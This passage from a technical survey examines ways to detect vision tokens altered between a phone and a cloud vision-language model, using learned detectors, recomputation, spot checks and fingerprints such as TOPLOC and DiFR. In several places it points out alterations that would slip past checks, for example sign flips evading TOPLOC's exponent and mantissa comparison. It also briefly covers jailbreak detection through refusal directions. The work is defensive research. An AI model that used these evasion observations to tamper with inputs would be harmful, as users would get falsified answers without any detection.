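To test the calculations for vision tokens, researchers could calibrate the detection rules on about 10,000 clean photographs, then alter 1, 6, 12, 35 or 122 tokens per photograph in a separate test set. They would apply all four basic alterations to scattered and adjacent tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, and report each rule's detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. They should also record the models' answers, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test altering fewer than 10% of tokens, and altering 12 might not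 change the total a model reads from the receipt.

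## Learned detectors of altered features

Statistical tests compare tokens with averages and covariances that an operator chooses in advance. A learned detector uses a neural network, which can pick up more complicated regularities, such as which features normally occur together. An operator can train it only on clean features and flag features that don't fit the patterns it learned, or train it on labelled examples of clean and altered features. A detector trained on labelled examples may do poorly on kinds of tampering missing from those examples.

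Nobody appears to have tested a learned detector on requests with only a few altered tokens. The closest work is *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026), which tries to detect features altered between the device and the server. Its attacker uses the *AdVAR-DNN* method to replace the whole feature map.

### An autoencoder trained on clean features

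An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses its input into a short code and a decoder network that tries to rebuild the input from that code. After training on clean features, it should rebuild new clean features well and unfamiliar ones badly. Yousefi and Debroy use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code. Training keeps the codes of clean features close to a standard bell curve.

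When VGG19 is split at layer 20, the feature map h has 14 × 14 × 512 numbers, or 100,352 in total, and the code z has 128. The detector works as follows:

1. The operator collects feature maps during a period presumed free of attacks and trains the autoencoder on them. An extra network shifts the codes of clean features to imitate anomalies, and training pushes the decoder to rebuild the shifted codes differently from the originals.
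2. For each new feature map, the server calculates the reconstruction error ‖h − h_r‖², where h_r is the rebuilt map.
3. It calculates the latent shift ‖z − z_t‖, where z_t is a reference code. This is meant to measure how far z lies from where the codes of clean features normally fall.
4. It takes the residual |h − h_r| for each number separately, then finds the median of these residuals and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median.
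5. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around a single group of examples, checks the four scores. It has learned the boundary from clean maps, and the server refuses any map whose scores fall outside it.

Yousefi and Debroy tested the detector on VGG19, AlexNet and MobileNet with images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a separate autoencoder for each split point and describe a test set of 2,800 clean and 1,200 altered feature maps.

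Checking one map took between 6.5 and 46.9 milliseconds on a server with a workstation graphics card, and the time grew almost in proportion to the size of the map. If that trend holds, checking the 2.5 million numbers in the receipt example would take about 0.28 seconds.

The design would be awkward to scale that far. Its first layer connects every input number to every unit, so even with 128 units, that layer would need 321 million weights for the receipt. The design also requires inputs of a fixed size, but Qwen2.5-VL produces more tokens for larger photographs. A small autoencoder that processes one token at a time would avoid both problems.

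### Channel noise and false alarms

Yousefi and Debroy began with a simpler detector that used only the reconstruction error and latent shift, and flagged any map whose two scores fell outside a set radius. On a clean channel, it caught 94.5% of altered maps with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. On a noisy channel, it caught 95.8%, but the false alarm rate rose to 30.1% because the noise made more untampered maps look altered.

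They also tried a one-class support vector machine on the same two scores, but the published results contradict each other. On the clean channel, they report a precision of 100%, which means no false alarms, but also a false alarm rate of 88%.

The simulated noise comes in bursts that leave most numbers alone and change a few a great deal. It follows a distribution with infinite variance, so one number can occasionally be wrong by enough to dominate the reconstruction error, which squares every difference. Yousefi and Debroy therefore added the median and MAD, which are much steadier because more than half of the numbers must change before either can move without limit.

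The table shows results for VGG19 split at layer 20. Each AUROC range covers five attack strengths.

| Noise level | Share of maps affected | Chance that a number in such a map changes | VGG19 accuracy lost (points) | AUROC without median and MAD | AUROC with median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.35–0.73 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Severe | 30% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.31–0.65 | 0.56–0.85 |
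| Extreme | 50% | 15% | 8.29 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.47–0.69 |

Moderate noise barely reduces the classifier's accuracy, but it leaves the simpler detector near chance at most attack strengths. Adding the extra features improves detection considerably, though under extreme noise the detector that uses them also falls to near chance.

An AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 is still modest. The published balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of clean maps accepted) implies that, at the thresholds used under moderate noise, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to between 24% and 37%. If the two rates were equal, even the best result would mean flagging about 12% of clean requests, which is far too many when attacks are rare.

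One result under severe noise suggests that a stricter threshold might not help. At an attack strength of 0.8, the detector's balanced accuracy is 73% but its AUROC is only 0.56, which can happen only if it separates attacked maps from clean ones poorly at other thresholds. Perhaps the noisiest clean maps score higher than most attacked maps. Raising the threshold would then make the detector miss attacks before it removed those false alarms.

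Yousefi and Debroy's published F1 scores, which combine precision with the detection rate, don't match the test set they describe. With 30% of the maps altered and an overall accuracy of 86.7%, F1 could be at most 0.82, but they report 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of altered maps, so it is probably the safer measure here.

The detector's performance also depends heavily on the split point. With severe noise and an attack strength of 0.8, AUROC was at least 0.99 for VGG19 split at layer 12, 16 or 18, but 0.56 at layer 20. Yousefi and Debroy explain that attacks at deeper layers produce features that look more like clean ones. MobileNet doesn't follow this pattern under extreme noise, where the detector scored 0.62 at layer 20, 0.94 at layer 40 and 0.91 at layer 50. For AlexNet, the detector did better under severe noise than under moderate noise at three of the four split points.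 The results have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is chance.

Channel noise shouldn't affect the receipt example. The phone sends tokens over TLS, which either delivers the exact bits or fails, so the result for a clean channel is more relevant. Camera noise enters before the encoder and is already present in the clean features used for training. Channel noise is a more serious problem for systems that turn features directly into radio signals and accept small errors.

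### Tampering or traces of an autoencoder

The detector may partly be recognising the attacker's own variational autoencoder, which produced all the altered maps in the test. The attacker encodes the intercepted features, moves their code a fraction ν (the attack strength) of the way towards another code, and decodes the result.

At strength zero, the code is unchanged, so the decoder should return a copy of the original features. The *AdVAR-DNN* tests had already shown that such copies can be poor, and here the copies alone had an attack success rate of up to 97%, for MobileNet split at layer 20. A detector could therefore score well by recognising poor copies, whether or not anyone had tried to change the answer.

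Yousefi and Debroy did not test this inference, but it fits their results under moderate noise, where AUROC rises only from 0.82 at attack strength 0.2 to 0.86 at full strength. If the detector mainly measured how far the attacker had moved the code, moving it five times as far should have raised AUROC more. They also chose an autoencoder for the detector partly because the attacker uses one.

A simple check would be to run the detector on copies made at strength zero. If it flagged them about as often as the deliberate attacks, it would mostly be detecting traces left by the autoencoder that makes the copies. Such a detector might miss a sign flip in vision tokens, which involves no autoencoder and would leave no such traces.

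### A change confined to a few tokens

The median and MAD are poorly suited to detecting the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested. Yousefi and Debroy added these two measures because they hardly change when severe noise alters about 10% of the numbers in a map. An attack with a 10% budget alters the same share, so it should hardly change them either.

If the residuals follow a bell curve and the unaltered tokens are rebuilt as well as before, altering a tenth of the numbers raises the median residual by at most 13%, however large the alterations are. The reconstruction error would rise by more, but noise raises it too. In practice, the unaltered tokens would probably also be rebuilt less well, because the encoder combines the whole map into one code. That would help the detector by an unknown amount.

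Scoring each token separately should work better. Bursts of noise affect scattered numbers, so even severe noise would change only about 205 of a token's 2,048 numbers and leave its median residual low. Negating a token or adding noise throughout it changes nearly all of its numbers, which could raise the median sharply. The server could then combine the token scores with a count or maximum test, as it would with simpler statistics. Nobody seems to have built such a detector for vision tokens.

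How well it worked would depend on the alteration. The simplest autoencoder is linear and has no offsets. It rebuilds a token v as Pv, where P keeps only the part of v that lies in the 128 directions in which clean tokens are largest. The reconstruction error is ‖v − Pv‖², and the four basic alterations affect it very differently:

- A sign flip changes the residual from v − Pv to its negative, which has the same length, so the error stays exactly the same. The code also changes sign, so a score based on the code might still detect the flip.
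- Masking gives an error of zero, because the autoencoder rebuilds a token of zeros perfectly. The server would have to flag unusually low errors as well as high ones.
- Gaussian noise spreads over all 2,048 directions, and the code can hold only 128 of them. At the published strength, the error would be about 1,900 times the token's original squared length, whereas a clean token's error can't exceed its squared length.
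- Permutation goes undetected, as in any test that scores tokens one at a time.

Real autoencoders have offsets and nonlinear units, so negating a token would usually change the reconstruction error somewhat. But training on clean tokens lowers the error for those tokens without guaranteeing a high error for anything else.

Tokens copied from an edited photograph are even harder to detect, because each one is a normal output of the encoder. A detector would have to examine several tokens together to find the ones that don't match their neighbours. An autoencoder for small groups of tokens might do this, but the mismatch could be slight.

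### Attacks and hardware faults

A failing chip in the edge device can also corrupt features. The operator might then replace the device instead of looking for an intruder. A group at the Politecnico di Torino has built classifiers to distinguish such faults from tampering.

In *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small network could tell from the features whether a fault or an attack had altered them. They used ResNet-50 with an added bottleneck that compresses the features to 2 to 12 channels. To simulate faults, they flipped bits in 0.4% to 10% of the values the device calculated. To simulate attacks, they repeatedly adjusted a photograph to change the overall size of its features until the server's answer changed.

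The classifier's accuracy was highest with six channels, at 93.91%, and lowest with three, at 75.91%. It assumes that something has already gone wrong and has no category for clean features, so it would need another detector to determine when to use it.

The researchers ran the attack for 300 steps on each of 50 photographs, which gave 15,000 altered feature maps before they discarded some. Successive versions of a photograph are nearly identical, so if some went into the training set and others into the test set, the results would overstate accuracy on new photographs. Esposito and colleagues suggest that the small number of images may have limited how well the classifiers generalise.

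The paper describes an attacker who exploits the wireless link between the device and the server, but its experiment alters the photograph before it reaches the encoder. The device therefore sends features that are correct for the altered photograph. This is a different threat from changing tokens in transit.

The group's later study, *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2026), uses 2,500 photographs and adds a clean category, so the classifier now has to detect a problem as well as identify its cause. The table gives the results.

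| Channels | F1 (%) | Clean maps classed as attacks (%) | Attacks classed as clean (%) | Extra operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.04 | 15.66 | 13.06 | 26.59 |
| 2 | 96.66 | 6.43 | 2.86 | 26.74 |
| 3 | 97.84 | 4.42 | 2.01 | 31.07 |
| 6 | 96.09 | 5.22 | 6.53 | 33.33 |
| 9 | 98.51 | 0.40 | 4.02 | 34.32 |
| 12 | 98.65 | 0.80 | 4.02 | 34.52 |

Esposito and colleagues recommend three channels as the best compromise between accuracy and computation. The F1 of 97.84% for this version looks about a point too high, because its detailed results imply about 96.8%. The results for 12 channels also contain a mistake, as the percentages for attacks add up to only 91%.

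The false alarm rates come from about 250 clean maps. The 4.42% rate for three channels corresponds to 11 false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2.5% to 8%. The 0.40% rate for nine channels corresponds to a single false alarm.

In the three-channel version, simulated faults changed the spread of the features far more than attacks did. The standard deviation was 0.70 in clean maps, 0.74 in attacked maps and 0.11 in faulty maps. Even so, the classifier identified attacks about as often as faults (97.96% and 96.69%). It never mistook a clean map for a faulty one in any of the six versions.

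The researchers say some attacks escape detection because they are optimised to produce features that resemble clean ones. That doesn't match the procedure they describe, in which each step changes the photograph to increase the overall size of its features. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise unusually large features, which would help little against an attack that leaves their size unchanged, such as a sign flip.

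The new classifier was more accurate than an older type of detector based on Mahalanobis distance, and it added much less computation. The older detector, adapted to the same features, reached F1 scores between 64% and 90% and added about 180% to the number of operations. But the study explicitly assumes that the communication channel is intact, so it offers no direct evidence about tokens altered on the link.

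### Detectors inside vision transformers

Vision transformers are closer to the receipt example because they process images as tokens. Detectors for these models also look for altered images. The alteration usually happens before the encoder's first layer, so its effects can spread through many layers before the device sends anything.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) measured this spread in a 12-layer transformer. They made small changes to 500 images so that the model's final summary of each would match that of a different image, then compared every token with its clean counterpart after each layer. The share of tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their clean counterparts fell from 99.6% after the first layer to 1.9% after the last.

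A detector for altered images should therefore have more evidence to use after the later layers. If tokens are instead altered on the link, the other tokens arrive unchanged, and the altered ones start to affect them only as the server runs the language model. A detector inside the language model might detect this spread, but the server would first have to run some of the model's layers on the altered data.

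*Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on the features of the summary token, which many vision transformers add to the image tokens and use to choose the final label. This token gathers information from the whole image through attention. The detector is a single linear layer that computes a learned weighted sum of the features. The researchers report AUROC scores above 0.95 for three pretrained models and six kinds of attack.

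One of those attacks, Patch-Fool, alters a single patch of the image. If the image is the usual 224 pixels wide and each patch is 16 pixels wide, that is one of 196 patches, or about 0.5% of the image. The attack cut the accuracy of the smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, from 72.34% to 5.11%, so a very local change can severely reduce accuracy and still be detectable.

This resembles the problem of a few altered tokens, but the alteration happens earlier. The altered patch passes through every layer of the encoder, so its effects can reach the summary token. If someone alters image tokens after the encoder has finished, a summary token that the device has already computed stays the same, and *Protego* would not detect the change. The server would need a similar detector for a later position, such as the last position before the language model starts its answer.

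In *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) use Grad-CAM to produce heat maps of which parts of an image influence the model's decision. They find that the maps for altered images differ from those for clean ones. Their approach could in principle be useful when the altered tokens attract much of the model's attention, as negated tokens may. However, they designed it for images, and a normal heat map for a question about a receipt would depend on the question.

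### Detectors for models that combine images and text

A detector can also use a vision-language model to check how an image relates to text. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses models similar to CLIP, which turn an image and a piece of text into vectors that should be similar when the two match. The detector compares each image with a fixed set of general descriptions and analyses the whole pattern of similarities.

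It uses that pattern to calculate how strongly the image matches each of seven broad categories, whether related descriptions get similar scores, and how far the scores are from those of clean images. It also changes the image slightly and measures how much the scores move. A small network combines these measurements into one decision, and the vision-language model stays unchanged.

A cloud server that receives only tokens could not use this detector without changing it. The server has no photograph to modify for the stability test, and the tokens in Qwen2.5-VL are inputs to a language model rather than a single image vector that can be compared with descriptions. The server could apply small changes to the tokens instead, but this would first require measuring how clean tokens respond.

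Vashagh and Razavi-Far also describe two earlier detectors. GeoDetect measures whether an image's vector lies unusually far from those of clean images, much as the Mahalanobis test does for tokens. PIP gives a vision-language model an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention pattern. PIP might be the easiest to adapt, because the server already has the tokens and the language model it needs. Using the same question for every image would also remove one source of variation between requests. However, it would require at least one extra pass through the language model.

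*HiddenDetect* (2025) monitors the hidden states of vision-language models for jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. It measures how strongly the hidden state at the last position points in a direction associated with refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, harmful and ordinary requests were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, and the final layer was less reliable.

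The method needs no additional training, but it relies on a shift towards refusal, which is the wrong signal for protecting the receipt. A request for a total is harmless whether or not someone has altered the tokens, so there is no particular reason to expect tampering to cause that shift. The result does suggest that anyone building a detector for altered tokens should test several layers, since the last one may not be the best.

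None of these transformer and vision-language detectors appears to have been tested on altered tokens. They could still complement authentication by catching some photographs altered to mislead the model. They might not catch a receipt with a different total printed on it, because it may be an ordinary image.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacker in Yousefi and Debroy's tests has no access to the detector and can't query it for scores. The attacks in the Turin studies also don't account for the classifier. Detection rates measured this way are upper bounds on the same detectors' rates against the best-informed attacker.

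To see why, fix the detector's threshold and let A be the set of alterations that would achieve the attacker's aim within the budget. Write D(a) for the detection rate of an alteration a. An attacker who is unaware of the detector picks some alteration a₀ from A without considering D. One who knows the detector can pick whichever alteration in A has the lowest detection rate. Since a₀ is one of the options,

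min D(a) ≤ D(a₀), where the minimum is over all a in A.

Knowing about the detector can't make an attacker's best attack less effective, because the attacker can ignore that knowledge. But this doesn't show how much the knowledge helps. A detector that catches 95% of attacks by people unaware of it might catch nearly as many informed attacks, or almost none.

A MAC doesn't have this problem, because it is designed to be secure even if the attacker knows the algorithm, as long as the key stays secret. A learned detector has no such guarantee, because it fits a boundary to examples and may classify some harmful alterations as normal. Keeping the detector secret may make those alterations harder to find, but secrecy is a weak basis for security when designs are public. Yousefi and Debroy, for instance, have released their code and data, which also makes their results easier to check.

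Vashagh and Razavi-Far evaluate their detector against attackers who take it into account, which is a more demanding test. The result is still an upper bound on the detector's robustness, because someone may later find a stronger attack. They also test attacks that were missing from the training data. This is a separate problem, since a classifier can fail on an unfamiliar attack even if the attacker doesn't know the classifier exists.

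This uncertainty affects false alarm rates less, because they are measured on clean requests, which the attacker doesn't choose. They should hold as long as the clean requests stay similar. The basic autoencoder detector's 30% false alarm rate on a noisy channel is therefore stronger evidence against it than its 95.8% detection rate is for it.

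## Comparing tokens with a recomputed reference

Recomputing the tokens on a trusted machine gives the server a reference, so nobody has to predict what tampering looks like. The drawback is that the encoder has to run again on the same photograph.

Comparing the received tokens with this reference can catch changes made at any point after encoding, including on a compromised phone. It should also catch tokens that an attacker copies from an edited photograph into the original matrix, since a single photograph probably wouldn't produce that mixture. It can't detect a false photograph that the phone encodes correctly.

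### Running the encoder twice

Recomputing every request requires the most computation. The encoder in the receipt example performs roughly three trillion multiplications, nearly as many as the language model needs to process the resulting 1,225 tokens. A server that does all this work has no use for the phone's tokens, because it could take the photograph and run the whole model itself. Full duplication makes more sense when a third machine does the recomputing, such as a trusted computer in the same building or another worker in a chain.

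*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for permanent replication at two to three times the original. Two copies can reveal a disagreement, but a third is needed to identify the wrong one by majority vote. Even then, honest copies on different hardware may not agree exactly, so the comparison requires a rule for what counts as the same result.

The server can't save much computation by recomputing only a suspicious token. Attention mixes information from different regions of the image, so the token that covers the total on the receipt also depends on the rest of the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL limits attention to small windows in most of its encoder layers, but four layers, including the last, let every patch attend to every other. To compute one token, the server therefore needs the second-to-last layer's output for all 4,900 patches, so it can skip some work only in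 the last layer and the projector.

The server also needs the photograph. Sending it uncompressed adds 2.9 million bytes to the request, which takes about 1.0 second on 5G and 3.7 seconds on 4G at the speeds used earlier. A JPEG might be a tenth of that size, but JPEG compression changes the pixels, so the phone would have to compress the photograph first and run the encoder on the decompressed version. The server would have to use the same decompression software as the phone.

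Sending the photograph also gives up some privacy. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping raw data on the client as a main reason to split a model. Sending tokens already gives up some of that privacy, since Leggio and colleagues showed that a trained program can rebuild images from them. But anyone who obtains the photograph can read the receipt without training a program.

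### Random spot checks

The server can reduce these costs by checking a random sample of requests. If it audits a share q of all requests, and an audit always detects an altered one, the probability of catching an attacker who alters k requests is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Share of requests audited | 1 altered request | 10 altered requests | 100 altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
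| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

If the server audits 2% of requests, it returns the language model's answers to an average of 49 altered requests before it audits one. An attacker who wants to change the total on one particular receipt avoids an audit 98% of the time. Spot checks are therefore useful for finding a device that tampers persistently, but they do little to protect any single answer.

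Audits add little data transfer or computation, however. Auditing 2% of requests adds an average of about 58,000 bytes per request for uncompressed photographs, or 1% of the size of the tokens, and the server repeats 2% of the encoder's work. The other 98% of photographs stay on the phone.

The phone must not know in advance which requests the server will audit, so the server should ask for the photograph only after the tokens arrive. This means the phone has to keep each photograph for a while. The phone should also send a hash of the photograph with the tokens. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the audit request and then search for a photograph that fits the altered tokens. If a phone often fails to produce the photograph, the server should treat that as suspicious, because an attacker could otherwise avoid every audit by claiming a lost connection.

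Networks of paid workers rely on spot checks to make cheating unprofitable. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model with help from untrusted machines, validators can check random batches, reward valid work and penalise invalid work. Yao and colleagues show that the penalty must exceed the money saved by cheating divided by the probability of being caught, assuming the system never punishes honest workers by mistake. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 20 times the saving.

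This reasoning fails against an attacker who wants something other than to save on computing costs. Malware on a phone has no deposit to lose, and one altered receipt may be worth far more than the electricity needed to encode it honestly.

Auditing a language model is also faster, relative to the original computation, than auditing a vision encoder. Generating text one token at a time uses graphics processors inefficiently, but an auditor already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* reports a speed-up of up to 100 times. A vision encoder already processes all the patches of an image together, so an audit on the same hardware would take about as long as the original computation.

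### How far each alteration moves the tokens

Once the server has a reference, the simplest comparison is the relative distance between the two matrices, ‖V̂ − V‖ / ‖V‖, where each length is the square root of the sum of all the squared numbers. Suppose all L tokens have the same length ℓ. Negating a token moves it by 2ℓ, so negating a share ρ of them gives

‖V̂ − V‖² = 4ρLℓ² and ‖V‖² = Lℓ²,

and the relative distance is 2√ρ. That is 63% at a budget of 10%, and 5.7% when the attacker negates one token out of 1,225.

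The next table gives the calculated distances for all four alterations. The distances for permutation are based on an assumed cosine similarity of 0.5 between the exchanged tokens. The smallest permutation is a swap of two tokens.

| Alteration | Whole matrix, smallest change | Whole matrix, 122 tokens altered | One altered token by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | 5.7% | 63% | 200% |
| Masking | 2.9% | 32% | 100% |
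| Gaussian noise, published strength | 129% | 1,430% | 4,500% |
| Permutation | 4.0% | 32% | 100% |

The values in the last column don't depend on how many tokens the attacker alters, so a server that compares tokens one by one avoids the dilution that weakens whole-request tests. This takes no extra computation. Comparing individual tokens also handles natural outliers better. If 24 clean tokens had ten times the norm of the others, negating one ordinary token would change the whole matrix by only 3.3%, but that token would still differ from its reference by 200%.

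Recomputation therefore also catches the sign flips and permutations that several of the reference-free tests miss.

### How much honest machines differ

The reference is never quite exact. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. *DiFR* cites a test in which a language model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input, with random sampling turned off.

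The size of these differences depends heavily on the number format. One rounding step changes a number by at most about 0.000006% in the four-byte format FP32, 0.05% in the two-byte format FP16 and 0.4% in BF16, another two-byte format common in language models. Yao and colleagues used FP32 and found that results from different GPUs typically differed by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth. Tolerances that tight would reject honest results in FP16 or BF16.

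Using the same chip and software on both machines can remove the differences altogether. *DiFR* describes kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) that always give the same result on fixed hardware, so an auditor using them can require an exact match. An operator that supports only a few phone models could keep one of each for audits, but it would have to confirm that their chips behave this consistently.

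Otherwise, it needs to measure how far honest phones differ from the server. Nobody seems to have published that figure for phone chips or for quantised vision encoders, which store numbers with fewer bits. The nearest evidence comes from *VeriLLM*, which ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4, a laptop and tablet chip, and on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. About 3% of the 1,024 values compared had a different exponent (the part of a floating-point number that gives its power of two). When the graphics card ran a quantised version of the model and the M4 ran the full version, the share rose to about 17%.

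These shares don't convert into a relative distance, but a calculation shows why quantisation matters. If the largest number in a token is four times the token's standard deviation, rounding the token to 8-bit integers changes it by about 0.9% of its length, and rounding it to 4-bit integers changes it by about 16%. If one outlier is 20 times the standard deviation, the 8-bit error rises to 4.5%, because the same 255 levels have to cover a wider range. That is close to the 5.7% change in the whole matrix from negating one token. Quantisation inside the encoder's 32 layers would add to the error.

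The server can avoid most of this by recomputing with the same quantised weights and rounding rules as the phone. Yao and colleagues likewise treat a quantised model as a separate model that needs its own calibration. Quantisation could help, since adding integers gives the same total in any order. A fully integer encoder might produce bit-for-bit identical outputs on different chips, but many quantised models still use floating-point numbers for some steps.

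If honest tokens differ from their references by 10%, a limit of 50% per token is well above that difference and well below the changes caused by sign flips, masking, noise and most exchanges between dissimilar tokens. An attacker could still move every token by almost half its length in a carefully chosen direction. A tighter limit reduces that freedom, so it is worth measuring honest differences for each phone model instead of choosing one generous tolerance for all.

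Calibration also requires deciding which machines count as honest. *DiFR* pools results from different graphics processors and ways of dividing the work, then flags any result that diverges more than those do. For one model, a standard software library differed from the others about as much as a deliberate reduction in precision did. The researchers left that library out of their main results because they reasoned that accepting it would hide real faults.

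### Fingerprints

A fingerprint reduces the data that must be sent and stored, but the auditor still has to run the encoder. In the receipt example, a trusted computer in the user's home could encode the photograph and send the server a few kilobytes instead of another five megabytes. The server could also keep fingerprints of the tokens it received for later audits.

An ordinary hash is no use for this, because a rounding difference in one number changes the whole hash. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a fingerprint that survives rounding. It relies on the observation that large numbers in a hidden state are much less prone to serious rounding errors than small ones. For a language model, the method works as follows:

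1. Once every 32 word-pieces, the provider finds the 128 largest values in the final hidden states and notes their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial, in modular arithmetic, that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. Storing the polynomial's 128 coefficients takes less space than storing the pairs.
3. The auditor recomputes the hidden states, finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At a position missing from the provider's list, the polynomial gives an arbitrary number that almost certainly doesn't match.
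4. The auditor rejects the result if more than 38 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also compares the mantissas (the digits of each number), and rejects the result if they differ by more than 10 units on average or by a median of more than 8.

Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for the full hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Creating it takes 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it takes 81 milliseconds in the published comparison. Ong and colleagues tested several graphics cards and attention implementations, and honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Altering the prompt produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model at least 125. They report no false positives or false negatives, but warn that small changes, such as a slight reduction in precision, are harder to detect.

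These results don't apply to a few altered vision tokens. Some of the prompt alterations were only four word-pieces long, but their effects had spread because the model processed them through every layer before the provider took the fingerprint. The effects of a change made after encoding would not have spread.

Suppose each fingerprint covers a pool of 32 vision tokens, and each token contributes about four of the fingerprint's 128 values. Masking a tenth of the tokens would then cause about 12 mismatches, well below the limit of 38. If each fingerprint instead covered one token in every 32, an attacker who altered a single token would have a 97% chance of choosing one that no fingerprint covers.

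Sign flips are an even bigger problem. The published procedure compares exponents and mantissas but not signs, and negating a number changes only its sign. If the procedure selects the largest values by magnitude, as the paper's reasoning implies, a fingerprint of negated tokens would pass. This matters little in the original setting, where a provider gains nothing by reversing signs, but it would be a serious flaw here. A server that adopted the method would need to add a sign comparison.

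Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, handles signs correctly. It multiplies each hidden state a by a random matrix P with only a few rows and stores the result as a short fingerprint, f = Pa. The auditor calculates f̂ = Pâ from its own hidden state â and measures ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between hidden states usually produces a large difference between their fingerprints.

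With eight rows and two bytes per number, fingerprints for all the tokens in the receipt example would take 19,600 bytes. If the server allowed each token to differ from its reference by 5%, a negated token would pass about once in a trillion tries, assuming P is unrelated to the token. The eight secret sums proposed earlier for noisy radio channels use the same idea. P must likewise stay secret, unless the server chooses it after the tokens arrive.

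In tests on language models, Activation-DiFR distinguished 4-bit quantisation from full precision with an AUROC above 0.999 after two tokens. The hardest case was a subtler loss of precision in a model that ran on one type of GPU and was checked on another. In that case, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUROC near 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

*DiFR* tests systematic faults, and its settings suit them. A provider can save space by storing fingerprints for only some positions, and the auditor clips extreme scores before averaging them. A model with the wrong weights gives slightly wrong results almost everywhere, so neither step discards much evidence. But with some positions skipped, the auditor could miss an altered token entirely, and clipping would reduce the influence of one that it did find. For vision tokens, the server should store a fingerprint for each token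 and look at the largest difference.

### Auditing a chain of workers

In a chain, the auditor must also work out which machine is responsible. *VeriLLM* does this by adding recomputation to the workers' signed hash trees:

1. The scheduler, which relays the hidden states between workers, also signs each hash-tree root.
2. After the model has finished its answer, other workers act as verifiers. Those assigned to a stage receive the recorded input to that stage and rerun only its layers.
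3. Each verifier commits to its own result before it sees the original worker's result, which prevents copying.
4. The verifiers compare the two results. They must also reveal numbers from randomly chosen positions to prove that they did the work.

Verifiers start from the input that a worker actually received, so an earlier worker's error doesn't count against that worker. If the worker signed an output that doesn't follow from that input, the worker is at fault.

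The same logic helps in the receipt example if the phone signs its tokens. If the signature is valid but the tokens don't match the photograph, the change happened on the phone. The cause could still be malware, a dishonest owner or a failing chip.

Recomputation doesn't always identify the responsible worker. Shi and colleagues found that deviations within the accepted tolerance can do great harm, and that in 10 of the 12 configurations they tested, the checks never identified the right worker.

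*VeriLLM*'s calibrated comparison is also poorly suited to detecting manipulation with a small budget. It accepts a result if fewer than 5% of exponents differ, the remaining differences are mostly of the expected kinds, and the average signed difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Masking 61 of the 1,225 tokens in the receipt example would change just under 5% of the exponents, which alone would not break the first rule. Sign flips change no exponents, and their positive and negative differences could largely cancel in the average. The paper also describes a plain average of absolute differences, which would register sign flips, but averaging over all tokens would shrink the effect of a single one.

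The random sample of revealed numbers can be more sensitive, but only if the verifier treats one clear mismatch as a failure instead of requiring most of the sample to agree. If a share α of the numbers is wrong, a sample of (1/α) ln(1/δ) numbers misses them all with probability at most δ. To have a 99% chance of including at least one wrong number, the sample needs about 46 numbers when a tenth of the tokens are altered and about 5,600 when only one is. Even 5,600 numbers take up only 11,000 bytes.

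*VeriLLM* claims a verification overhead of about 1% of inference, but its figures vary. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the text gives an overhead of 0.78%, while the time breakdown shows 33 milliseconds of recomputation in a 1.37-second request, or 2.4%. Recording the results on a blockchain adds another 1.1%. These figures are low partly because a model processes finished text faster than it generates new text, so they wouldn't apply to a vision encoder.

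Verifiers can be dishonest too. If a quarter of 100 verifiers are dishonest and the system picks five at random, the dishonest ones will form a majority 9.8% of the time. *VeriLLM* lets a worker appeal to a larger group after a rejection, which protects honest workers from a dishonest majority. But a dishonest worker approved by such a majority has no reason to appeal, so the system relies on an honest verifier to submit a cryptographic proof of the error. The paper describes the overhead of such proofs as prohibitive.

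### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Yao and colleagues' system, TAO, sets a separate tolerance for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, rather than one for the whole model. To set these tolerances, they ran each model on four types of graphics processor with 50 sample inputs and recorded how much the results of each operation differed between processors. For each operation, they took the largest difference between any two processors at each of a series of percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, and tripled it.

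A provider publishes its result along with a commitment to the model, input and output. Most results then stand without further work. If someone recomputes a result and finds a difference beyond the tolerance, the two sides settle it in stages:

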